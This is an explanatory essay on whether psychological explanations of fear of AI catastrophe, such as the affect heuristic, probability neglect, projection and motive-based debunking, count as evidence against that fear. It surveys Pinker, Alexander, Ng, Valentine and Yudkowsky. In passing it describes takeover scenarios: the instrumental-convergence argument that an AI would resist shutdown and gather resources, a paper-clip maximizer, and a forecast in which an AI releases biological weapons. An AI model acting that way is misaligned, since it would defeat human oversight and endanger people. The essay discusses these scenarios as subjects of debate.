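# Does explaining the fear of AI catastrophe psychologically count as evidence against it?

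## What does it mean to explain away a fear?

To explain away a fear is to attribute it to something other than the danger, and then to treat that explanation as a reason to take the fear less seriously. For example, a woman sees a plane crash on the news and cancels her flight for the following week, saying that flying is dangerous. A friend tells her, "You only think that because of the footage."

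Suppose he is right that she would have boarded without a thought if not for the footage. It is still unclear what he means. He may mean that her belief is false and flying is safe. He may mean that she has no good reason for her belief, whether or not it is true. Or he may be talking mainly to the others at the table, who have just heard her call flying dangerous, and mean that they should give her word less weight.

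He would need different evidence for each of these. To show that her belief is false, he needs facts about planes, such as accident rates, and the story of how she became afraid contains none. (Inferring that a belief is false from its origin is called the genetic fallacy.) To show that her belief is unsupported, he has to show that the footage is her only evidence. If she also knows that the airline has been skipping engine inspections, her belief has other support, even though the footage may have started her thinking. Her word counts for less with the others to the extent that she would have said the same thing however safe flying was. Even if they discount it, they can still want to see the inspection records.

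The same ambiguity affects arguments about AI. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Mass unemployment or a flood of fake videos would not count. Some people expect such a catastrophe, and some of their critics attribute that expectation to dread, vivid imagery or a taste for apocalypse. This is psychological debunking, which uses a psychological explanation of why people hold a belief as a reason to trust the belief less. An explanation alone isn't debunking, since a biographer can explain why someone came to fear dogs without taking a view on whether dogs are dangerous. The phrase "trust less" is vague in the same way as the friend's remark.

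Psychological explanations of the fear can draw on research into how people judge risk, especially work on the affect heuristic and probability neglect. Showing that either one actually produces belief in AI catastrophe requires evidence about the people who hold that belief.

### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels, a feeling psychologists call "affect". Someone wondering how dangerous nuclear power is, for example, may instead answer the easier question of how she feels about it. If one feeling drives both judgments, then whatever makes a technology seem riskier should also make it seem less useful, even though risk and usefulness have no such fixed connection in the world. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rerunning an experiment from 2000. Its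 1,552 American and British participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits, and rated both again. Texts that played up the risks lowered the rated benefits, texts that played down the risks raised the rated benefits, and texts that played up the benefits lowered the rated risks. Only the texts that played down the benefits failed to shift the other rating as predicted. It is less certain that feeling causes this pattern, because, as Efendic and colleagues point out, neither they nor the original experimenters showed directly that affect carries the effect from one rating to the other, and people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad".

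### Probability neglect

With the affect heuristic, a bad feeling raises the estimate of a risk. A feeling can also leave the estimate unchanged but make it irrelevant. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong emotion, concern about it hardly changes with its probability. The clearest demonstration available to Sunstein in *Probability Neglect* (2002) was an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001).

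Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to name the most they would pay to avoid it. Each participant was given one outcome, either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and one probability, either 1 percent or 99 percent. The median offer to avoid the penalty was $1 at 1 percent and $18 at 99 percent. For the shock, it was $7 and $10.

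Someone who weighs an outcome by its chance will pay roughly p × v, where p is the probability and v is what she would pay to avoid the outcome if it were certain. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent should then multiply the offer by 99. For the penalty it multiplied the offer by 18, and for the shock by 1.43. Put another way, if a nearly certain shock is worth $10 to avoid, a 1 percent chance of one is worth about ten cents, and the median offer was seven dollars. (Sunstein describes the penalty figures as consistent with the standard model. That is a little generous, since a 1 percent chance of losing $20 is worth twenty cents and people offered a dollar.)

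*Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve fear. It argues that the contrast is between money and everything else. Anyone can multiply twenty dollars by 0.01, but it's much less clear how to multiply a shock by 0.01. If this is right, the $7 and the $10 reflect how hard it is to calculate with things that don't come as numbers.

There is also little replication evidence. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which failed. It repeated a different experiment from the paper, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite film star. Among the original 40 participants, 70 percent preferred the kiss when the prize was a 1 percent chance, and 35 percent when it was certain. Among the 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 47 and 51 percent, a small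 difference in the opposite direction. This counts against the general theory that people are less sensitive to probability when outcomes are emotional, but it neither confirms nor refutes the shock result.

Sunstein's own experiment happens to avoid the problem with money, because all of his participants were pricing the same kind of harm. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, on a scale of seven amounts running from $0 to "$800 or more". He sorted them at random into four groups. Two groups priced a risk of one in a million and two a risk of one in 100,000. At each level of risk, one group read a plain mention of cancer, while the other read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. These were the average offers, with medians in parentheses:

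| Cancer risk eliminated | Plain description | Gruesome description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

A tenfold rise in the risk raised the average offer by 173 percent among students who read the plain description, and by 81 percent among those who read the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a gap in this direction, but it was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that emotion was responsible. The firmer result is that, across all four groups, a tenfold rise in the risk only roughly doubled the average offer, from $103.57 to $220.73. The students who read the plain description also fell far short of a tenfold increase, so people handle small probabilities badly even when they are calm. Sunstein cites other work in which people would pay the same average insurance premium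 against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, later reported a rerun at Harvard Law School that showed a starker pattern. When the risk rose tenfold, the average offer rose from $59.21 to $241 under the plain description, but only from $211 to $250 under the gruesome one. However, the groups were as small as thirteen students, so one or two large offers could move an average. Better support comes from experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which both papers describe. These compared radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with radiation from radon in the basement, which mostly doesn't. People reacted the same way to a one in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a one in a million risk, but with radon the difference in probability did matter. The objection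 from McGraw, Shafir and Todorov doesn't apply here because neither hazard is a sum of money.

More recent researchers have looked at choices instead of prices. In *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) had 153 students choose between pairs of medications, each with a stated chance of a side effect such as insomnia or memory loss. The students also chose between pairs of monetary gambles, which replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount that student would have paid to avoid it. For the gambles, a rule that multiplies each loss by its probability best described the choices of 81 to 89 percent of the students, depending on whether they had to hurry. For the medications, the choices of about 61 percent were better described by a rule that picks whichever side effect would feel less bad and ignores how likely it is. In an earlier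 experiment, *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) recorded what information people looked at before choosing, and found that they paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. Only the monetary losses were given as numbers, so the rival explanation could apply here too. Philips and colleagues grant that they can't fully rule it out, but cite a study in which the difference persisted even with a price printed next to each side effect.

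### Caring too much and believing too much

In all of these experiments, the participants knew the probability because the experimenters had told them. Those who offered seven dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock need not have thought the shock was likely. Their mistake was in how they used the probability to decide what to offer.

Suppose instead that the woman with the canceled flight says she knows the risk is minute but still won't get on the plane. Sunstein describes people like her, who take the train after a crash partly to avoid the anxiety of the flight, while admitting that the statistical risk is exceedingly small. Her friend can no longer tell her that she only thinks flying is dangerous because of the footage, since she doesn't think it's dangerous. He can still say that she shouldn't change her plans because of such a tiny risk, but then he is criticizing how much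 she cares about it. She might answer that six hours of terror is bad even if the plane lands safely.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) bases a theory of choice on this kind of split, in which people's feelings at the moment of deciding influence their choice separately from their assessment of the odds. In one study that Sunstein takes from that review, people named the most they would pay for various risky investments. Their prices changed with the probabilities of gain and loss, as they should, but their reported worry hardly changed.

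Vivid footage can also change what people believe. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so a week of crash coverage makes crashes seem more frequent. Sunstein distinguishes this mistake about the probability from probability neglect, in which a person doesn't use the probability at all, but he adds that in practice it will often be hard to know which explains someone's behavior. For example, people offer more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, although the second policy covers everything in the first. Sunstein thinks this happens because people focus on images of disaster and neglect the probability, but someone who had come to think terrorism very common might make the same offer.

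A debunker's argument depends on which psychological mechanism is at work. If someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in five, probability neglect can't by itself explain why she chose that number. The debunker would have to explain it by something like the affect heuristic or the availability heuristic. Probability neglect better explains the fear of someone who would be just as alarmed if the chance were one in ten thousand.

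Strong concern about an unlikely outcome is not always a mistake, either. Sunstein gives the example of a risk of one in 500,000, which a single person may sensibly ignore but a regulator should not if 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them would be harmed. The sign of probability neglect is that concern stays the same when the probability changes, so the level of concern at any one moment isn't enough to identify it.

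### A red light on a white wall

When there is a belief to criticize, philosophers have a standard way to separate two of the things the friend might have meant. Suppose a man sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. Then someone points out a red lamp shining on it. He has lost his reason for thinking the wall is red, because a white wall would look much the same under that lamp, but he hasn't gained a reason for thinking it is white. The fact about the lamp is an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think that one's support for a belief is worthless, but not a reason to think the belief is false. If the decorator instead shows him the empty paint tins, and all of them held white paint, he has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief is false.

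"You only think that because of the footage" can undercut, but it can't rebut without accident statistics or other evidence about planes. It also undercuts only what the woman took from the footage, just as the lamp gives no reason for doubt to a man who saw yesterday in daylight that the wall was red. If he phones his wife to tell her the wall is red, and she knows about the lamp but not about yesterday, she is right to give his report little weight, although he is right to go on believing it. The friend's remark can likewise reduce the weight the others at the table should give the woman's word without weakening the reasons she has apart from the footage.

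Red lamps can make white walls look red, but a visitor who merely mentions this has given the man no reason to doubt that the wall in front of him is red. The visitor also has to show that such a lamp is on. Similarly, the experiments on shocks, arsenic and side effects are evidence that certain distorting influences exist, but a debunker still has to show that one of them affected how a particular person formed a particular belief.

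## Who explains belief in AI catastrophe psychologically, and what do they conclude?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might soon wipe out humanity. Within days, commentators were explaining why he believed this. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the technology writer Nathan Hamiel (2026) called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and joked that Coxon had been inhaling the factory's fumes. Hamiel then promised to answer Coxon's statements directly and to explain why people get drawn into believing in AI extinction, though only the direct answer could show that Coxon is wrong.

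People were explaining the belief psychologically before this episode, and they draw different conclusions. Some think the belief is plainly mistaken and want to explain why it is popular. At least one thinks the danger is real and worries about the people who fear it.

### Pinker on pessimism and projection

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave two of the best-known explanations in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, part of which he adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. One is that pessimists always find something new to dread. Pinker writes that people live longer, healthier and safer lives than they used to, and pessimists who have to admit this reply that a catastrophe is coming anyway. He says they warned for half a century of overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, "the four horsemen of the modern apocalypse", and have lately added runaway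 AI. Psychologists might call part of this negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than equally large good ones, although Pinker doesn't use the term here.

This explanation applies equally to the fear of nuclear war, yet Pinker calls nuclear war a serious and unsolved challenge and wants the world's arsenals cut to zero. So by his own account, a fear can belong to a long line of apocalyptic warnings and still be about a real danger. He needs other arguments to show that AI is less of a threat than nuclear weapons.

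His other explanation is projection. Pinker says people who fear AI imagine intelligence as a single substance, of which animals have a little, humans have more, and future machines will have more still. Humans have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate animals, so these people expect a smarter machine to do the same to humans. Pinker replies that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and doesn't come with any particular goal. Humans want to dominate their rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them that desire along with the ability to reason. A designed machine could resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

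Pinker claims that people mistake a quirk of their own species for a feature of intelligence in general. If someone expects a hostile machine only because clever humans are often hostile, he has given her an undercutting defeater, meaning that her reason no longer supports her belief. He has shown that intelligence alone wouldn't make machines dangerous, but not that they will be harmless.

Many people who fear AI would deny that they reason this way. In a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker mocked the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he seemed not to know the argument from instrumental convergence. According to that argument, even a machine with no desire to dominate has reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both would help it reach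 almost any goal.

Pinker's 2018 article also discusses an AI that is given the goal of making paper clips and, taking its instructions literally, turns everything into paper clips, including people. This machine isn't trying to dominate anyone, so projection can't explain the fear of it, and Pinker doesn't say that it does. He argues that the scenario is self-refuting because it requires humans who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant.

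Most of the rest of his case is also about machines. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality, so faster computing won't make a machine omniscient. An AI that designed a better chip would still need factories, energy and imported materials to make it. Some of this is out of date. Pinker described the AI systems of 2018 as idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they weren't set up to solve, and he knew of no project to build a general one. But his conclusion that the fear is unfounded rests mainly on these arguments about machines.

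Pinker later wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist community, a loose group devoted to reasoning better, and of the effective altruist community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. His comment, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), describes the habit as starting from a couple of assumptions and reasoning abstractly from there, adding one dubious assumption after another.

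This could be a good reason for doubt, because a long chain of uncertain steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. For example, five independent steps that are each 70 percent likely have only about a 17 percent chance of all being right. However, a 17 percent chance of extinction would still be alarming, so the critic has to say how doubtful each step is, which is an argument about AI rather than about the habits of the people who fear it.

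Some believers may also not have the habit. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) replied to Pinker's book that a careful case for AI safety doesn't depend on cognitive biases. The case is that the risk, though improbable, deserves at least modest resources. If the reply is right, the worry has independent support, meaning evidence or argument that doesn't rely on the suspect habit.

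### Science fiction and cults

Another common suggestion is that the fear comes from fiction. Pinker traces the robot uprising to Frankenstein and the Golem, and the paper-clip scenario to King Midas and the genie with three wishes. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, describes takeover scenarios as based "less on science than science fiction". Psychologically, this would be the availability heuristic again, with films in place of crash footage. Neither offers evidence that films have had this effect. They point out a resemblance to fiction, but real events can resemble fiction too, as the Moon landing resembled a Jules Verne novel.

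Comparisons with religion are usually about the believers as much as the belief. In *The cult of AI armageddon*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) describes effective altruism as a lavishly funded ideology whose followers think their high IQs and moral reasoning make them uniquely able to prevent disasters. She writes that their broadly utilitarian code permits an occasional lie for the greater good, and that they may count their own growing wealth and power as part of that good. As evidence of their influence, she cites the millions that prominent effective altruists have put into Anthropic.

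If Stock is right, their warnings deserve less trust. But a liar doesn't believe what he says, so lying would explain why people *say* that AI may kill everyone without explaining why anyone believes it. The investments are evidence of who paid for what, but they don't show that anyone has lied.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discounts Coxon's testimony more selectively. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies, but he also defends Coxon against people who had called him a Democratic operative or an entry-level employee. Marcus trusts Coxon on what people at the two companies are thinking, because Coxon had spent about three years there, but trusts him less on matters outside his expertise.

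### Valentine on distress

Valentine (2025), who joined the rationalist community in 2011, addressed *Consider chilling out in 2028* to its members. He recalls that his parents heard when they were young that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and that they met every later scare, from the year 2000 computer bug to the end of the Mayan calendar, with weary recognition. His father's theory was that people can't bear to look at their own mortality, so they suppress the fear, which then affects how they see the world. On this theory, they find a plausible problem and need it to be the end of everything.

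Valentine has come to doubt that the fear of AI catastrophe is all about death. He suggests that many very smart people may carry a pain from infancy, before they had words or a sense of objects and time. An infant in pain cries so that someone will hold it. An adult with the same pain might express it by describing the world as horrifying. If friends reply that they find it terrifying too, the adult feels heard but not comforted, and so describes something worse. A group of such people would grow steadily gloomier whether or not the danger was increasing. This would be an off-track process, one that produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true.

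Valentine still thinks there's "a real concern" about AI and some sound logic behind it. He had ordered a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and supported the push to publicize it. He isn't sure that his trauma theory is true, admits that it might be hard to disprove, and says that readers who are confident they aren't confused can sensibly ignore it. He asks the others to check themselves and, if things feel about as dire in 2028 as they did in 2025, to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

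One of Valentine's stories shows how someone can accept an emotional explanation without giving up the belief. At a retreat around 2015, he was telling a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said that he didn't follow all of it, but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. Looking back, he thinks that his ideas were sensible and that he was also upset.

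A reader pointed out a problem with using 2028 to test the theory. Most people this reader knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to come around 2032 to 2037, so they would expect an uneventful 2028 anyway. Growing alarm doesn't settle the matter either, because trauma or real progress in AI could produce it, and Valentine agrees that AI has progressed. He asks readers to help work out in advance what each explanation predicts.

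### Ng on motives

Ng tries to explain why people who know a lot about AI take what he considers extreme positions. Some of his explanations are about money, such as companies using fear to get governments to burden their competitors. Others are more psychological. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, gets attention or praise for it, and makes a stronger one next time. After a few rounds, the person feels obliged to stay consistent with these earlier statements, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias.

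This explains how warnings might become more extreme, but not why the speaker made the first mild statement, before anyone had rewarded him. It also covers only what people say in public, and a speaker who exaggerates for an audience may privately hold a more moderate view. In that case, the audience should discount the exaggeration but could still ask about the moderate view.

Ng concludes that the extinction scenarios are unrealistic, but he doesn't claim to have shown this by listing motives. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy he usually sticks to its effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He finds motives useful for empathizing with people and predicting what they will do, and he discloses one of his own, a strong attachment to open source. But he thinks arguments about the substance "ultimately carry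 the most weight".

### The Pinker and Alexander letters

A public quarrel broke out in the autumn of 2026 over whether critics had stuck to the substance. On September 20, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who cowrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which an AI exterminates humanity, challenged Pinker to a public debate. He said that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous".

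In another post that day, Alexander accused Pinker of making or helping to spread several claims about people who fear AI, including that they fear it only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that they should be laughed out of the room. If this is accurate, his complaint is reasonable, because he can rebut an argument about how intelligence works but not the fact that he is male. An audience that has learned to laugh at him may also never hear his answer.

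The claim about men also needs more support than Pinker's "alpha-male" remark, because the alpha male in that remark is the imagined machine. Anyone who explains the fear by male status anxiety would have to show that men who worry about their status are more likely to fear AI catastrophe.

On September 26, Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, turning down the debate. He said such events reward zingers and tempt people to treat a complicated issue as a choice between two sides. He apologized for any inadvertent offense, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called him paranoid. He still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paper-clip machine, but wrote that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He said his main contribution had been a set of arguments, and he listed four.

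The 2018 article largely supports Pinker, since most of its discussion of AI concerns intelligence, goals and engineering. His 2023 comment supports him less well, because in it he says that a community shares a bad habit of reasoning. That may be true and worth saying, but it is a claim about how far to trust certain people as well as about an idea. Alexander had also complained about other people's remarks that Pinker had promoted, so identifying Pinker's own words addresses only part of the complaint.

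In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and that he would answer the four arguments before turning to Pinker's honor.

The first argument was that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a power that can grow all the way to omniscience, whereas any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that he needs no such theory. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that abilities tend to improve together. For example, the models that translate best are also the best at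 writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each skill.

He also reviewed Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the debate turned to a puzzle about how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Earlier models had failed it, but GPT-4 could solve it.

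Pinker's record also bears on his argument. If his view of intelligence led him to expect less progress than there was, that's evidence against the view. It's weaker evidence against his point about experiments, since a model could improve at everything Alexander mentions and still have to wait for laboratory results. Alexander offered a psychological explanation too, but only after giving his evidence, when he told Pinker that by now "I feel like you're just being stubborn".

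The following week, Alexander (2026) challenged explanations by commercial motive in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Philip Ball gives one such explanation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which treats AI doom as a story imposed by the industry.

Pinker's (2026) long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, appeared on November 23. It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins's (2026) satirical review in Rand's voice, Pinker called such odds "moods with decimal points".

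That phrase is a psychological debunking of the numbers, close to the idea that people judge risks by how they feel (the affect heuristic). If Alexander's figure only reflects his mood, nobody else should rely on it, but the right figure isn't necessarily lower.

According to Robbins, the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the world. For example, Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Four days after the long answer, Michael Shermer (2026) introduced an interview with Pinker, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, and he too asked mostly direct questions about AI, such as whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

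### What the two sides disagree about

Psychological explanations can seem more important to the dispute than they are, because insults attract attention. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked at what people say when they argue for their views at length. They used a set of language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into 1,943 conclusions and their premises, including unstated ones. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The researchers sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values.

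Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and classified 82 percent of the pairs as contradictory, compared with 37 percent for conclusions about AI and jobs. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about questions such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

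None of the five types is specifically for claims about why the other side believes what it does. A remark such as "they only think that because of *The Terminator*" would count as a causal claim, like LeCun's claim that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages as a spam filter does. The two would need very different evidence, since one is about people and the other is about machines. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that the podcast favors technical argument, so psychological explanations may well be more common on social media.

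The study also gives a rough check on Pinker's complaint about chains of dubious assumptions. Across all the topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47, a difference of less than half a premise. The researchers counted the premises but didn't try to judge how dubious they were.

A debunker could accept all these findings and still say the pessimists felt the dread first and found the premises later. Koçak and colleagues can't rule this out, because they analyzed the reasoning speakers expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led the speakers to their opinions.

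## Is it a fallacy to judge a belief by its origin?

Even if the pessimists felt the dread first and found their premises later, many logic teachers would say that this has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and that thinking otherwise commits the genetic fallacy. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) warns his own students against the fallacy but thinks that many textbooks overstate the rule against it.

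### Doing the sum first

The textbook reasoning is that the truth of a belief doesn't depend on who holds it or how they came to hold it. Someone who believes that the cat is on the mat is right if the cat is on the mat, whether she is a priest or a convict, and whether she looked at the mat or took a blow to the head. Klement also imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she will lose the election otherwise. Her motive is no reason to think the position wrong, just as her courage would be no reason to think it right if she had taken it at the cost of campaign donations.

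Logic students often hear that the chemist August Kekulé came to believe the benzene molecule is a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. He later confirmed the structure by experiment. McBrayer (2018) points out in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* that it would have been silly for someone at Kekulé's lecture to object that he got the idea from a dream.

C. S. Lewis thought that people had made a habit of this sort of objection, and he named it in a 1941 essay. His rule was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong" (quoted in Futility Closet, 2023). He imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. An acquaintance who wonders whether this is wishful thinking can't find out by studying the man's psychology and has to work through the sum himself. If the sum is wrong, the man's wishes may explain the mistake.

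He called the opposite practice Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, five-year-old Bulver hears his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain the error. One of the claims that Alexander complained about, that people fear AI only because they are male, is the same kind of answer, though the question about AI is harder.

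Lewis didn't deny that beliefs have causes. He calls a reason a special kind of cause, in a line that a reader quotes in the comments on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). He objects that the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent with only causes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave similar advice about catastrophes at the end of *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a long survey of biases. He says that anyone who suspects a psychological error should first refute the factual errors that matter. If there are none, he asks, why does the psychology matter? He gives the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilization. A reader might call it apocalyptic, and a symptom of the author's inability to cope with a technological society. That could be fair criticism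 of a novel, but anyone who wants to know the yearly chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

He thinks some accusations of bias are harder to abuse than others. A critic who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its own parts, will naturally list the details he doubts, and the two of them will be discussing the facts again. Pinker's complaint about chains of dubious assumptions could develop in this way, but a critic who diagnoses a taste for apocalypse has no similar details to list.

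Yudkowsky's rule is convenient for him, since critics like to explain fears such as his psychologically, but rejecting the rule for that reason would be Bulverism. The rule also restrains his own side, which could otherwise dismiss critics by citing the several biases in his chapter that would lead people to take extinction too lightly.

The advice works best when somebody can do the sum, as with a bank balance that takes ten minutes to check. Nobody can check a forecast about AI that way, and a reader who has followed the letters between Pinker and Alexander may not know which of them is right. She has to decide partly by how far she trusts each man's judgment. If a friend adds up the restaurant bill after four glasses of wine, the reader can doubt the total without finding a mistake. So one answer to Yudkowsky's question is that the psychology can matter to people who can't tell whether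 there is a factual error.

### The Napoleon pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce invented a case in which the origin of a belief clearly matters. A pill makes anyone who swallows it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A man who has believed this for years discovers that somebody once slipped him the pill. Joyce thinks the discovery should undermine the man's faith in the belief, which seems right. The man now has a reason to give up the belief, even though it is true.

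McBrayer concludes that "there's no such thing as a genetic fallacy". He accepts that a belief's origin is sometimes irrelevant, as Kekulé's dream was once there was experimental evidence for his theory. But someone who draws a marble from an urn where 90 percent of the marbles are white has good reason to think it's white before she looks. Likewise, if a belief comes from a source that is right 90 percent of the time, we have good reason to think it's true.

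An origin can also count against a belief, as in McBrayer's example of a gas gauge. A driver believes that her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend then discovers that the wire between the tank and the gauge is cut, she has an undercutting defeater, like the man who learned about the red lamp. In another version, the factory installed the float wrongly, so the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty. Learning this gives her both an undercutting defeater, because she loses her reason for thinking the tank is full, and a rebutting one, because she gains a reason for thinking it is empty.

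A debunker who wants to conclude from psychology alone that there will be no AI catastrophe has to show that dread makes people expect disasters mainly when none are coming. Klement calls a source of belief that is usually wrong "anti-reliable" and thinks such sources are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever her parents believe. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and so is right half the time.

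The many failed predictions of the end of the world, which a debunker might cite, don't make dread evidence of safety. Suppose someone asks an eight-ball whether the world will end this year, and it answers yes. If she believes it, she is very probably wrong, but only because the world very probably won't end this year anyway. The eight-ball's answer gives her no evidence either way. If dread is equally unconnected with danger, someone who discounts it should go back to whatever her other evidence supports, and any case that the risk is low has to rest on that evidence.

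A psychological explanation is the right reply to one kind of argument, in which people treat somebody's belief in a claim as evidence that it is true, as they sometimes do. When Coxon resigned, for example, a listener might have reasoned that he had probably seen something alarming, because a researcher wouldn't otherwise leave such a job. Klement would call this an inference to the best explanation of Coxon's belief, and a critic can answer it by offering a better explanation. If Coxon would have been just as frightened by a harmless technology, his fear is not evidence of danger.

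Klement compares inferences of this general kind to concluding that a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will buy something. The conclusion is reasonable until one notices that he is also wearing a ski mask and carrying a pistol.

This sort of reply only affects people who were relying on Coxon's word. McBrayer makes a similar complaint about a debunking argument from Joseph Bulbulia, a scholar of religion. Bulbulia argued that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not there were any, so its popularity is poor evidence for them. McBrayer accepts this but calls it a hollow victory, because hardly any believers give the popularity of their belief as a reason for it. Someone who shows that films have made people imagine killer robots faces the same difficulty, unless the people he is criticizing treat those films as evidence.

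The Napoleon pill example has limits too. McBrayer imagines that the person who swallowed it is a historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and toured the battlefield. Her studies give her plenty of independent support for her belief, so the pill needn't trouble her. Even someone who knows no history can find a good reason for his belief within seconds by looking up who won on his phone. Someone who loses her reasons for expecting an AI catastrophe will need much longer to find out whether there are others.

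### The debunking argument, premise by premise

Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), is concerned with attempts to discredit moral beliefs by pointing to their evolutionary origins. He argues that these follow a familiar pattern that people use on all kinds of subjects. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief. (This is the causal premise.)
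2. The process is off-track, producing the belief whether or not it is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

McBrayer's historian shows that something is missing. A pill explains why she first believed that Napoleon lost, and the pill is off-track, but her belief is justified anyway. The argument needs another premise to rule out independent support. Applied to a programmer who thinks that an AI catastrophe is likely, the full version is:

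1. Dread explains why the programmer thinks that an AI catastrophe is likely.
2. Dread is off-track on this subject, so it would have led her to think this whether or not a catastrophe was likely.
3. She has no independent support for her belief.
4. So her belief is unjustified.

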